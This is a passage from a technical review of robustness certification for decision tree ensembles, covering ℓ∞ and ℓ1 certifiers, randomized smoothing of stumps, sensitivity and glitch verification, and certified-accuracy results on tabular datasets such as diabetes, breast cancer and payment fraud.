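| Web spam | 0.0004 | 216 s | 5 s |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |

Calzavara and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to 100 times in their introduction, but the largest ratio in these results is more than 800. They found no speed-up on the digits and have no clear explanation for this. Under the other norms, they compared their certifier with MILP. On web spam with a limit on the number of changed features, their certifier took 2 seconds and MILP took 902. In a separate test on clothing images, the speed-up grew with the number of trees, from about 10 times to more than 400 times at 125 trees.

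These ratios depend on the choice of competitor, and the comparison did not include Veritas, so the advantage over the best general verifier may be smaller. Regardless of the competitor, verification time for a large-spread ensemble under ℓ∞ is at most linear, while a general verifier may be unable to resolve some inputs.

### Compared with earlier provable boosting

Neither paper tests its models against the boosted trees of Andriushchenko and Hein. Calzavara and colleagues mainly aim to make verification efficient, so they call robust training complementary to their work and suggest that combining the two might improve robustness.

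Both groups used the digits 2 and 6, so their results can be roughly compared. The depth-four trees trained on the tree-wise bound had an exact robust test error of 3.8% at ε = 0.3, and the large-spread boosted ensemble had about 3% at ε = 0.03. If both groups scaled the pixels from 0 to 1, which seems likely from the numbers, the older depth-four trees withstand changes ten times as large with nearly the same error.

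The same linear-time calculation certifies both models. It is always exact for the large-spread ensemble and was nearly exact for the older trees. On this evidence, training on the bound looks like the better choice for someone who needs only ℓ∞ certificates. The large-spread condition is more useful when exactness must hold for every input, or when the limit is on the total change.

### What the restriction costs

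One drawback is that this restriction limits how many trees can use an informative feature. If the feature runs from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can use it at ε = 0.015, ten at ε = 0.05 and two at ε = 0.3. The diabetes data has eight features, and at ε = 0.05 ten trees can use each one, which is enough for 20 trees that use four features each. A single tree can still split on the same feature any number of times.

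Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may exclude a feature from all later trees, though they report that accuracy did not suffer in their experiments. But the three main datasets have between 254 and 784 features, and the ℓ∞ radii were at most 0.03. Their tests on Twitter spam are more informative because the data have far fewer features. On spam accounts, with 15 features that could each move by a tenth of their standard deviation, accuracy was 93%, two points below the ordinary model. On spam links, with 25 features, accuracy stayed at 99% even though each feature could move by 1.5 standard deviations. The first large-spread models for the links detected spam poorly, so the researchers gave spam more weight in training. There is still no test at a radius as large as 0.3.

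The other objection is that the user must choose ε before training. However, thresholds more than 2ε apart are also far enough apart for any smaller radius, so one model gives exact certificates at every radius below half of its smallest gap. Above that, the tree-wise bound is still valid but may be loose. Choosing a large ε to be safe leaves fewer thresholds available, and in the forests this often lowered accuracy.

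The reviewers of the 2025 paper were also concerned that all the experiments have only two classes. With more classes, the certifier compares the scores of two classes at a time, and the bound is exact only if the trees of both classes together satisfy the condition. An ensemble that classifies ten digits would therefore have to divide the same limited number of thresholds among ten sets of trees.

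## What an ℓ∞ certificate at one input leaves out

An ℓ∞ certificate covers changes in which each feature moves by at most ε. Wang and colleagues tested models with such certificates under other limits. They trained 20 boosted stumps on the breast-cancer data with Andriushchenko and Hein's method at ε = 0.3, and the robust test error under that limit was 10.94%. When an attacker could instead divide a total change of 1.0 among the features in any way, the error was 99.27%. A total of 1.0 is enough to move one feature across its whole range, which the ℓ∞ limit does not allow.

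A certificate also applies to only one input, so a model can be certified at every test point and still behave erratically in parts of the input space that contain no test points.

### When features share a budget

For a finite p above zero, the ℓp size of a change δ is

(|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

The ℓ1 size of a change to the input is the total change across features, and the ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance. In both cases, no single feature can move by more than the whole budget, so an ℓ∞ certificate at radius ε also covers every change of ℓ1 or ℓ2 size up to ε. This doesn't help with large budgets. If the features run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 1.0 lets an attacker replace the entire input, so only a model that always gives the same answer could be certified.

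As the section on exact certification explained, a shared budget turns certifying stumps into a knapsack problem. Suppose three stumps use three different features, the margin is 9.5 and the total change may be at most 0.10:

| Stump | Change needed to cross its threshold | Drop in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5 |

Crossing stump 1 lowers the margin the most, both in total and per unit of change. But this leaves 0.04 of the budget, too little to cross either of the other stumps, so the margin stays at 2.5. Crossing stumps 2 and 3 instead uses the whole budget and lowers the margin to −0.5, which flips the prediction.

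In general, the knapsack problem gives items with weights w_i and values v_i, and asks whether some selection weighs at most C in total and is worth at least D. Wang and colleagues turn any such problem into a stump ensemble:

1. Each item gets its own feature and one stump, which lowers the margin by v_i once the feature has risen by w_i^(1/p).
2. The margin at x is D − ½, where the values and D are whole numbers.
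3. The change may have an ℓp size of at most C^(1/p).

Crossing threshold i adds w_i to the sum of the p-th powers, and that sum cannot exceed C. So the attacker can cross a set of thresholds exactly when the corresponding items fit in the knapsack, and the prediction flips when their values total at least D. (The ½ avoids a tie at zero, which the printed proof handles inconsistently.) Exact certification of stump ensembles is therefore NP-complete for every p between zero and infinity, although it is easy under ℓ∞.

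Certifying a stump ensemble is also easy under ℓ0, which limits the number of changed features to K but not the size of each change. Every item in the knapsack then has the same weight, so the attacker takes the most valuable ones. The certifier computes the largest drop in the margin each feature can cause at any value, sorts the drops, and subtracts the K largest from the margin. Wang and colleagues found that changing one feature raised the error of the ℓ∞-trained stumps to 95.62% on breast cancer and 100% on diabetes. On the digits 1 and 5, where the stumps can use many pixels, the error was only 4.50%.

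### A bound for the budgeted case

Wang and colleagues use the budget table from their training method, described earlier, to certify stumps as well. Let H(a, j) be the lowest total that the first j features can reach with a combined change of at most a. For ℓ1,

H(a, j + 1) = min over 0 ≤ b ≤ a of [H(a − b, j) + C(b, j + 1)]

where C(b, j + 1) is the lowest value that feature j + 1 can contribute when it moves by at most b. For other values of p, the budget has to track p-th powers instead.

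The algorithm rounds changes in the attacker's favour. If a change is between four and five grid steps long, the algorithm looks up the effect of five steps but deducts only four from the budget. The result is a lower bound on the worst-case margin. The two step counts differ by at most one for each feature, and a finer grid makes the bound tighter.

On five datasets, the bound overstated the exact ℓ1 robust error by at most 0.1 percentage points, and computing it was 40 to 120 times faster than running a MILP solver. The ensembles had only 20 stumps each, so the comparison is weak evidence of how tight the bound is on large models.

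For deeper trees, checking leaf boxes in pairs is enough only when the perturbation ball is also a box, which it isn't under ℓ1. If an input is at the origin and the budget is 0.10, an attacker can reach the box where x_1 ≥ 0.06 or the box where x_2 ≥ 0.06. The two boxes overlap, but reaching the overlap takes a total change of 0.12. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure the distance from the input to the overlap before they accept a combination of leaves.

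They also trained stumps directly against ℓ1 changes and computed the robust errors exactly with MILP:

| Dataset | ℓ1 limit | ℓ∞ training: test error | ℓ∞ training: ℓ1 robust error | ℓ1 training: test error | ℓ1 training: ℓ1 robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 4.37% | 99.27% | 1.46% | 35.77% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.5 | 9.25% | 57.05% | 12.40% | 32.20% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 1.0 | 1.33% | 17.46% | 4.49% | 16.23% |
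| Digits 2 and 6 | 1.0 | 3.91% | 44.22% | 7.73% | 33.46% |

ℓ1 training reduced the ℓ1 robust error on all four datasets, but on the images it also raised the ordinary error by about three to four points. On the digits 1 and 5, that cost was larger than the gain. The ℓ1-trained models also had a higher ℓ∞ robust error than the ℓ∞-trained ones on all four datasets, so training for one limit doesn't replace training for the other.

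### Certifying a smoothed ensemble

Randomised smoothing avoids the knapsack problem by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input and returns the class that the original model gives most often. Let q be the probability of that class. If the noise in each feature is uniform between −λ and λ, no change of ℓ1 size below

2λ(q − ½)

can alter the smoothed prediction. The noisy copies of x fill a box with sides of length 2λ, and changing the input by δ shifts this box. At most (|δ_1| + … + |δ_d|)/2λ of its volume ends up outside the old box, so q can fall by at most that much. For ℓ2, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(q), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

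Computing q exactly is impractical for most models. The usual method estimates it from about 100,000 noisy copies of each input, so the certificate holds only with high probability, typically 99.9%. Even if the model classifies every copy the same way, the estimate shows only that q is above 0.9999, which limits the ℓ2 radius to about 3.8σ.

Horváth and colleagues compute q without sampling for stump ensembles. The noise is independent across features, so the outputs of the per-feature functions F_k are independent random numbers. Take the four-stump ensemble from the section on exact certification at x = (0.5, 0.4), with λ = 0.2. Feature 1 then varies between 0.3 and 0.7, and feature 2 between 0.2 and 0.6. The table shows the ensemble's total for each combination of contributions, with their probabilities in brackets:

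| | Feature 1 gives −0.1 (37.5%) | Feature 1 gives 1.1 (25%) | Feature 1 gives 0.2 (37.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 gives 0.3 (37.5%) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 gives 0.8 (57.5%) | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Feature 2 gives −0.2 (5%) | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Only −0.3 and 0.0 lead to the prediction −1, and their combined probability is 3.75%. So q = 96.25%, and the certified ℓ1 radius is 0.4 × 0.4625 = 0.185.

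Hundreds of features have far too many combinations to list. The algorithm adds one feature at a time and stores the probability of each possible total. To keep the number of totals small, it rounds every leaf value to a grid of typically 100 levels, so the result is exact for the rounded ensemble. Computing the certificates for about 2,000 test images of the digits 2 and 6 took 1.2 seconds with more than 500 stumps.

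The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original ensemble. Suppose two stumps on one feature add up to −1 between 0.48 and 0.52 and to +1 everywhere else. With λ = 0.2, the ensemble returns +1 for 90% of the noisy copies of the input 0.5, so the smoothed classifier returns +1 and keeps that answer for every change below 0.16. The original ensemble returns −1 at 0.5. Getting the guarantee therefore requires using the smoothed classifier for predictions. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (Mahler, 2026) also certifies a linear model built from a forest rather than the forest itself, and it measures changes by distance along the forest's branches instead of in the input features.

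The smoothed ensembles had much higher certified accuracy than Wang and colleagues' models:

| Dataset | Limit | Wang and colleagues | Horváth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | ℓ1, 1.0 | 64.2% | 83.9% |
| Diabetes | ℓ1, 0.05 | 68.2% | 72.1% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | ℓ1, 1.0 | 66.5% | 94.1% |
| Breast cancer | ℓ2, 0.7 | 60.6% | 82.5% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% |

The smoothed classifiers are more robust to ℓ1 perturbations. A looser bound can't explain the differences, because Wang and colleagues' ℓ1 results are exact. The smoothed classifiers were also at least as accurate on clean data, with 96.6% on the digits 2 and 6 at the ℓ1 setting, compared with 92.3%. But the smoothed ensembles were larger, with more than 500 stumps for that task instead of 40, so smoothing may not account for the whole gain.

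Smoothing works only if training takes the noise into account. For each training point, Horváth and colleagues calculate the probability that noise puts it on each side of a threshold, and they fit the stump to these probabilities. On the breast cancer dataset with σ = 1, the smoothed ensemble was 100% accurate. When they trained the stumps on clean data and smoothed them afterwards, accuracy was 26.3%.

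### Categories and unequal costs

Adding noise to a categorical feature such as occupation makes little sense, so Horváth and colleagues smooth only the numerical features. They also allow an attacker to change up to r_0 categorical features, and handle those changes by sorting, as for ℓ0. The certifier finds the most that changing each categorical feature could lower the total, then subtracts the r_0 largest drops from every total in the distribution before computing q. In the example, if changing one categorical feature could lower the total by 0.25, the total of 0.2 would also become negative, reducing q to 82.2% and the certified radius to 0.129.

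They tested this on census income data and a credit dataset. The results are balanced certified accuracies, which weight both classes equally, so the baseline of always giving the same answer scores 50%.

| Dataset | Changed categories | No numerical change | ℓ2 change of up to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0 | 77.5% | 63.3% |
| Census income | 1 | 66.0% | 47.4% |
| Census income | 2 | 51.4% | 29.3% |
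| Credit | 0 | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| Credit | 1 | 52.7% | 38.3% |
| Credit | 2 | 29.3% | 19.2% |

Horváth and colleagues point out that categories make the model more robust to numerical changes. With an ℓ2 change of 0.75, a census model that used only numerical features scored 27.4%, lower than the full model even when two of the full model's categories were under attack. But both scores are well below 50%. On the credit data, changing a single category removes nearly all of the model's advantage over always giving the same answer.

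Real attackers may also find some features cheaper to change than others, as in Treant's rules for falsifying census records. If moving feature k by one unit costs c_k, the limit becomes

c_1|δ_1| + c_2|δ_2| + … + c_d|δ_d| ≤ B

Multiplying feature k and its thresholds by c_k turns this into an ordinary ℓ1 limit, so the budget table works unchanged. Smoothing can also handle it with noise of width λ/c_k for feature k, so features with a larger c_k get less noise. The certificate then covers every change whose ℓ1 size, weighted by c_k, is less than 2λ(q − ½).

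Fixed per-feature weights have a larger effect. If setting feature k to any value uses c_k of the attacker's budget, the items in the knapsack no longer have equal weights, and sorting can miss the worst combination. Certification under this version of ℓ0 is also NP-complete, though dynamic programming over budgets is still practical when the weights are small whole numbers.

### Sensitivity anywhere in the input space

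Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often a model will be robust on similar inputs, but it gives no information about inputs unlike the test data. No model that returns both classes can be robust at every input, because inputs just on either side of its decision boundary get different answers. A property of the whole model therefore has to be more specific than robustness at every input.

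Verifiers for such properties have existed for several years. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) divides the input space into regions where every tree reaches a fixed leaf, then checks each region instead of individual points. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) accepts any question a user can express as an SMT formula, including how a model extrapolates beyond its training data. If the verifier can't settle the whole question, it returns the parts of the input space that remain uncertain. Devos and colleagues list fairness as one application. A verifier can search for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, but get different predictions.

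In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (2025), Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues study this problem for any chosen set of features. An ensemble is sensitive to the set if two inputs that differ only in those features get different predictions, both with high confidence. In an example from their slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, two loan applicants have the same age and gender, but one spends 55,000 and the other 50,000, and the model confidently approves one and rejects the other. Ahmad and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard.

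Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, strengthened this result by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for trees of depth one. ℓ∞ certification of stumps takes little compute, but a program searching for a sensitive pair can't treat each feature separately, because the other features must bring the total close enough to zero for the chosen feature to change its sign.

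For example, suppose the chosen feature contributes −½ or ½, every other feature contributes either 0 or some whole number s_i, and a constant subtracts G. The prediction depends on the chosen feature only if the other features' contributions add up to exactly G, so finding a sensitive pair means solving the subset sum problem. At a given input, those contributions are fixed, so the check is trivial.

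A pair found anywhere in the input space may not resemble any real case. It could describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Varshney and colleagues therefore also search for pairs close to the training data, which are stronger evidence of a practical problem.

### Counting the sensitive regions

One sensitive pair doesn't show how common the problem is. XCount, the counting tool from *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, a paper at the 2026 verification conference CAV, works with regions of the input space. The thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and together these intervals divide the input space into boxes on which the ensemble's output is constant. A box is sensitive if another box

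- has the same intervals for all features outside the chosen set,
- is at most d threshold crossings away, and
- has an output that differs by more than G.

In the paper's example, two features have two thresholds each, which gives nine boxes. With d = 1 and G = 80, only two boxes are sensitive. They are neighbours, with outputs of −15 and 70.

The number of boxes multiplies with every feature, so XCount splits the problem into subproblems. Each one fixes two nearby settings of the chosen features, which removes many branches from the trees. XCount then builds a decision diagram, a compact graph that represents every setting of the other features for which the two outputs differ by more than G. A box can be sensitive in several subproblems, so adding up their counts would count it more than once. XCount instead keeps a random sample of distinct boxes and estimates the total from it. In the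 experiments, it guaranteed an estimate within 10% of the true number with at least 90% confidence.

It solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, while the best general-purpose counter solved 721. In one application, the researchers trained boosted trees on the census data with increasing L1 regularisation, a penalty that discourages extra splits. Stronger regularisation generally reduced the number of sensitive boxes and barely affected predictive performance.

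The paper suggests that a regulator could require a credit-scoring model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The count of sensitive boxes would need further work to suit that rule, because it gives every box equal weight. A box that spans half the range of income counts the same as one that spans a few dollars, and a box that contains thousands of applicants counts the same as an empty one. The share of sensitive boxes can therefore differ greatly from the share of people affected. The count is more reliable for comparing models on the same data, provided they all use the same boxes. The regularisation experiment ensured this by combining the thresholds of all the models in each comparison.

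### Glitches

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a more specific fault. Suppose a university's admission model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical applicant with 8.65. Any cut-off separates some applicants with nearly equal grades, but a cut-off can't explain why the decision changes back. The paper defines a glitch as three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺, in ascending order along one feature and equal in all others, where the output falls and then rises again, or rises and then falls. Its magnitude is

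min{|F(x) − F(x⁻)|, |F(x) − F(x⁺)|} / |x⁺ − x⁻|

so large jumps close together count as more severe. The narrow bumps that ordinary boosting can create, described in the section on training stumps, have this shape.

Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth four. The proof again encodes a 3-SAT formula. Each clause takes up three levels of a tree, and the root above them tests an extra feature. Moving that feature through three nearby values produces a large enough glitch only if the other features satisfy every clause.

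The search is easy for a sum of stumps because moving feature k changes only F_k, so a program can examine each feature's step function separately. If the glitch must also change the predicted class, the other features have to bring the total close to zero, and the search is again a subset sum problem.

The paper argues that glitches are better evidence of a fault than robustness violations are, because many violations reflect real differences in the data. It calls a violation anticipated if training points within ε of the test point have different labels, unanticipated if they all have the same label, and inconclusive if there are too few training points nearby to tell. These are the results for one model on each of three datasets:

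| Dataset | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 389 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| ijcnn1 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 |
| Web spam | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 |

The diabetes results support the argument because nearly all the violations occur where the training labels conflict. The web-spam results do not support it, because 333 violations there have no such explanation. A search for glitches finds none of these violations, so a model can evidently pass either check and fail the other.

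Vikriti, an MILP tool from Chandra and colleagues, searches the whole input space and found glitches in almost every model they examined. It handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth eight within about an hour and a half. In one model for diagnosing breast cancer, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again as the average number of concave points on the cell boundaries increased slightly. More concave points usually indicate a higher risk, and three oncologists independently confirmed that the dip was an anomaly. The solver chose fixed values for the other measurements, so the example may not correspond to any real patient. The researchers suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not yet tested this.

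## Certified accuracy on tabular data

Three of the datasets in Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments are tabular. Two are small medical datasets, with 137 test cases for breast cancer and 154 for diabetes. The third tests recognition of non-coding RNA from eight features and has 271,617 test sequences. The robust errors below are exact, so the certified accuracy is 100% minus the robust error.

### Errors with and without an attacker

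Each cell gives the ordinary test error followed by the robust test error, in percent. Provably robust training minimises the exact worst-case loss for the stumps and the tree-wise bound for the depth-four trees.

| Dataset | ε | Model | Ordinary training | Chen and colleagues | Provable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | Stumps | 2.9 / 98.5 | 8.8 / 16.8 | 5.1 / 10.9 |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | Trees | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
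| Diabetes | 0.05 | Stumps | 24.7 / 54.5 | 23.4 / 30.5 | 27.3 / 31.8 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | Trees | 22.7 / 55.2 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| Non-coding RNA | 0.025 | Stumps | 4.7 / 42.8 | 11.6 / 23.2 | 11.2 / 22.6 |
| Non-coding RNA | 0.025 | Trees | 3.4 / 41.6 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 6.9 / 21.3 |

(For the ordinary RNA trees, the paper's main results give a robust error of 37.6%. Its appendix shows that this is the error under the cube attack, and that the exact value is 41.6%.)

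The breast-cancer trees have the best result. Provable training cut the number of patients an attacker could get misclassified from 111 to 9. It did not reduce ordinary accuracy, since all three tree models misclassify one patient without an attack.

On the other two datasets, provably robust training increased the error without an attack. The provably trained diabetes trees misclassified 42 patients, compared with 35 for the ordinary trees. On the RNA data, this error doubled, adding about 9,500 misclassified sequences, but about 55,000 fewer sequences were vulnerable to an attack.

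Depth matters less for robustness than one might expect. These are the results of provable training at each depth, again with the ordinary error first:

| Dataset | Stumps | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.1 / 10.9 | 2.2 / 10.2 | 0.7 / 6.6 | 0.7 / 8.8 |
| Diabetes | 27.3 / 31.8 | 28.6 / 36.4 | 27.3 / 35.7 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| Non-coding RNA | 11.2 / 22.6 | 7.2 / 21.6 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 6.6 / 21.1 |

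With robust training on the RNA data, going from stumps to trees of depth two lowers the robust error by only one percentage point but cuts the ordinary error by over a third. With ordinary training on the diabetes data, by contrast, the robust error rises from 44.8% at depth two to 83.1% at depth eight, although the ordinary error falls slightly.

On the diabetes data, the stumps have a lower robust error than the trees, at 31.8% compared with 35.7%. The exactly trained model is a single stump, which compares one measurement with one threshold. Larger models may have overfitted, since there are only 614 training records and a fifth of them are held out to choose the number of rounds. The difference is six patients, which could also be due to chance. However, Chen and colleagues' three stumps make fewer errors than the exactly trained stump, both with and without an attack.

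The tree-wise bound is nearly exact for the three tree models and is much faster to compute. It took 3.5 seconds for the whole RNA test set, compared with 31.9 minutes for the MILP solver.

### A classifier that never changes its answer

The baseline used earlier for the robust split rules always predicts the larger class, so its robust error is the share of examples in the smaller class.

Guo and colleagues report that the larger class makes up 65.1% of the diabetes data. That is 500 of the 768 records in the training and test sets combined, which leaves 268 (34.9%) in the smaller class. The smaller class makes up 35.0% of the breast cancer data and about a third of the RNA data.

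| Dataset | Always the larger class | Provable stumps | Provable trees | Baseline errors removed, stumps | Baseline errors removed, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 69% | 81% |
| Diabetes | 34.9% | 31.8% | 35.7% | 9% | none |
| Non-coding RNA | 33.3% | 22.6% | 21.3% | 32% | 36% |

The drop in error from 55.2% to 35.7% on diabetes only brings the trees level with a constant model, which makes the same prediction for every patient. If the test set has the same class mix as the full data, the constant model gets about 54 of the 154 patients wrong, while an adversary can make the trees get 55 wrong. The stump does better, with 49 wrong, but chance alone moves such a count by about six patients in either direction. In Guo and colleagues' comparison at the same ε, the best method was also less than two percentage points above the baseline. On breast cancer,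 the gap between 9 misclassified patients and the constant model's 48 or so is far too large to be chance.

The diabetes trees are still more useful than the constant model when nobody attacks them, with an ordinary error of 27.3%. Suppose that a worst-case change affects a share p of the patients, chosen at random. The expected errors, in percent, are then

- 34.9 for the constant model,
- 27.3 + 8.4p for the provably trained trees,
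- 27.3 + 4.5p for the provably trained stump,
- 23.4 + 7.1p for Chen and colleagues' stumps,
- 22.7 + 32.5p for the ordinary trees.

The provably trained trees beat the constant model unless p is above 90%. The ordinary trees beat the provably trained stump when p is below about 16%, but they lose to Chen and colleagues' stumps once p exceeds 3%. On these figures, someone worried about occasional bad measurements has little reason to choose either provably trained model for this dataset.

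Total error also counts false positives and false negatives equally. The constant model misses every patient with diabetes, so a screening programme could prefer a model with the same total error that finds some of them.

### The best that any model could do

A robust error of 30% might be due to a poor training method, or it might be unavoidable at the chosen ε. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) gives a way to determine which is the case for two-class problems.

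Two points with different labels conflict if they differ by at most 2ε in every feature. Their boxes then overlap, so no model can classify both correctly under attack. If conflicting points are paired so that no point belongs to more than one pair, any model makes at least one error per pair. The largest possible number of pairs is therefore a lower limit on the errors of any model. In the 22-point example from the section on robust splits, the six points of groups 3 and 4 can each be paired with a different negative point, which gives the minimum of six errors.

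A flexible enough model can reach this limit. By König's theorem for bipartite graphs, some set of exactly that many points includes at least one point from every conflict. If a model is allowed errors on those points, it can classify all the others correctly throughout their boxes. Standard matching algorithms compute the limit quickly, without training a model.

As ε grows, more boxes overlap and the limit rises until it equals the size of the smaller class. From then on, no model can beat the constant model, which always predicts the larger class. Vos and Verwer's curves show that this point varies greatly between datasets. At ε = 0.1, the limit is still zero for a dataset about defects in printing cylinders, but the constant model is already the best possible one for a dataset about blood donors.

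This also shows why a tie between methods is hard to interpret. In earlier experiments by Vos and Verwer, ordinary trees did as well under attack as robust ones on the blood-donor data and on a dataset about survival after breast surgery. The attack may have been too weak to matter, or too strong for any training method to help.

Vos and Verwer then chose three values of ε for each of eight datasets, placing the upper limit on any model's robust accuracy a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along its range. Across these 24 problems, the average robust accuracy of eight training methods ranged only from 69.2% to 73.5%. On the training data, optimal trees of depth one or two sometimes already reached this limit. Better training could not have helped in those cases, because the classes overlap too much at that ε.

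### What ε means in original units

In the diabetes data, the same ε corresponds to a different amount of change in each measurement. The ranges below come from the public data file, and the last two columns assume that scaling maps each measurement's lowest and highest recorded values to 0 and 1.

| Measurement | Recorded range | Change at ε = 0.05 | Change at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose (mg/dl) | 0 to 199 | 10 | 40 |
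| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 0 to 122 | 6 | 24 |
| Body-mass index | 0 to 67.1 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Age (years) | 21 to 81 | 3 | 12 |
| Pregnancies | 0 to 17 | 0.85 | 3.4 |

A change of 10 in glucose or 6 in blood pressure is plausible, since both vary from one reading to the next. An error of three years in a patient's age is much less plausible. A change of 0.85 in the number of pregnancies can't turn one whole number into another, but it can move a value of 2 across a threshold at 2.5, so a certifier counts a change that no real record could contain.

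The zeros cause a further distortion. A body-mass index of zero in this file stands for a missing measurement, and the lowest real index is 18.2. Without the zeros, the same ε would allow a change of 2.4 instead of 3.4, so coding missing data as zero increases the change an attacker can make by more than a third. A single extreme value at the top of a range has the same effect.

The certifiers accept a different interval for each feature. Chen and colleagues point out that using a separate ε for each feature would remove the need to rescale the data. A hospital could set the ε for each measurement from the instrument's known error and set the ε for age to zero. The published results on these datasets nevertheless use one ε for all features, mainly because this makes methods easy to compare.

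Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, go further and argue that perturbations limited only by an ℓp norm often violate the structure of tabular data. Their tool, AURORA, runs several attacks on a model and gives less weight to those that change a record too much. An attack counts in full up to a distance of

2C + Σ_j |median of feature j|

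where C is the number of categorical features and the sum covers the numerical ones. Its weight then falls, reaching a tenth at twice that distance. This replaces a hand-picked ε with a formula, but the formula is generous. Changing a category alters two columns, so the term 2C alone leaves room to change every category in the record. AURORA also only attacks models, so its scores are not certificates.

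### How researchers have chosen ε

Chen and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3 on breast cancer and 0.2 on both diabetes and the RNA data. Andriushchenko and Hein also used 0.3 on breast cancer, but lowered ε to 0.05 on diabetes and 0.025 on the RNA data so that robust models could still have a standard test error comparable to that of normal models.

The old values were clearly too ambitious. Chen and colleagues measured how far an attacker had to move an input, on average, to flip a prediction of their boosted trees:

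| Dataset | ε used in training | Ordinary trees | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Non-coding RNA | 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.054 |

The robust model withstands perturbations larger than its training ε on the breast cancer data, but only about a quarter of its training ε on the RNA data. For random forests on the RNA data, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* tried several values and chose a much smaller ε of 0.03 as a reasonable compromise between robustness and accuracy.

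Lowering ε this way makes the experiment informative, because at 0.2 the best diabetes model might be one that predicts the same class for every input. But it also means that the perturbation size is chosen to suit what the models can handle. The certified accuracy of 78.7% on the RNA data at ε = 0.025 describes the model correctly, but it is little evidence about whether real errors in those eight features stay below a fortieth of their range. Andriushchenko and Hein found that their trees consistently lost ordinary accuracy on both datasets as ε increased, so a user who needs a larger radius can expect a less accurate model.

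Comparing scores across papers is risky for the same reason. For example, the large-spread ensembles' 96% robust accuracy on web spam holds at a radius of 0.0008.

Gerlach and colleagues wanted to replace such choices with a rule that anyone could apply to a new dataset, so they used the radius at which an ordinary random forest loses a tenth of its accuracy. Their algorithm searches for this radius using Newton's method, with an exact MILP check at each step. They aimed for a small loss because large changes are easier to detect, and they cited detectors that catch up to 98% of attacks on tabular data.

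The resulting values of ε range from 0.06 for German credit records to 0.00015 for payment fraud, a factor of about 400. This is strong evidence against using one customary ε for every dataset. A radius based on a model's weakness may also have no practical meaning. On census data, the rule gives 0.0033. If the features run from 0 to 1, this allows a person's age to change by about three months, but the records list ages in whole years.

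### Six datasets, from training to verification

Gerlach and colleagues used these radii to compare eight training methods on six datasets, with at most 10,000 records from each. They repeated each experiment seven times and tuned every method for both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. This tuning included the training ε, which could therefore differ from the ε used for testing. The table shows the median accuracy of four of the methods, in percent, first without an attack and then under the worst one. The boosted stumps are those of Andriushchenko and Hein.

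| Dataset | ε | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Forest with Chen and colleagues' rule | Provably boosted stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 97 / 86 | 97 / 86 | 95 / 88 | 94 / 83 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92 / 83 | 94 / 92 | 94 / 88 | 92 / 90 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73 / 70 | 70 / 69 | 74 / 71 | 73 / 72 |
| Census income | 0.0033 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| Malware prediction | 0.007 | 58 / 41 | 59 / 58 | 60 / 57 | 60 / 60 |
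| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 77 / 10 | 77 / 76 | 76 / 73 | 78 / 78 |

(Although the paper's definition of robustness ignores whether a prediction is right, the reported values never exceed the ordinary accuracy, so they probably count only correct predictions.)

Robust training made the largest difference on payment fraud, where the ordinary forest fell from 77% to 10%. This relative loss of 87% is surprising because, under the rule, it should have been about a tenth. The malware forest lost 29%. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the forests separately in the two experiments, so the same radius can evidently have a mild effect on one forest and a severe effect on another trained on the same data. On wine, German credit and census income, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness was competitive with the robust methods.

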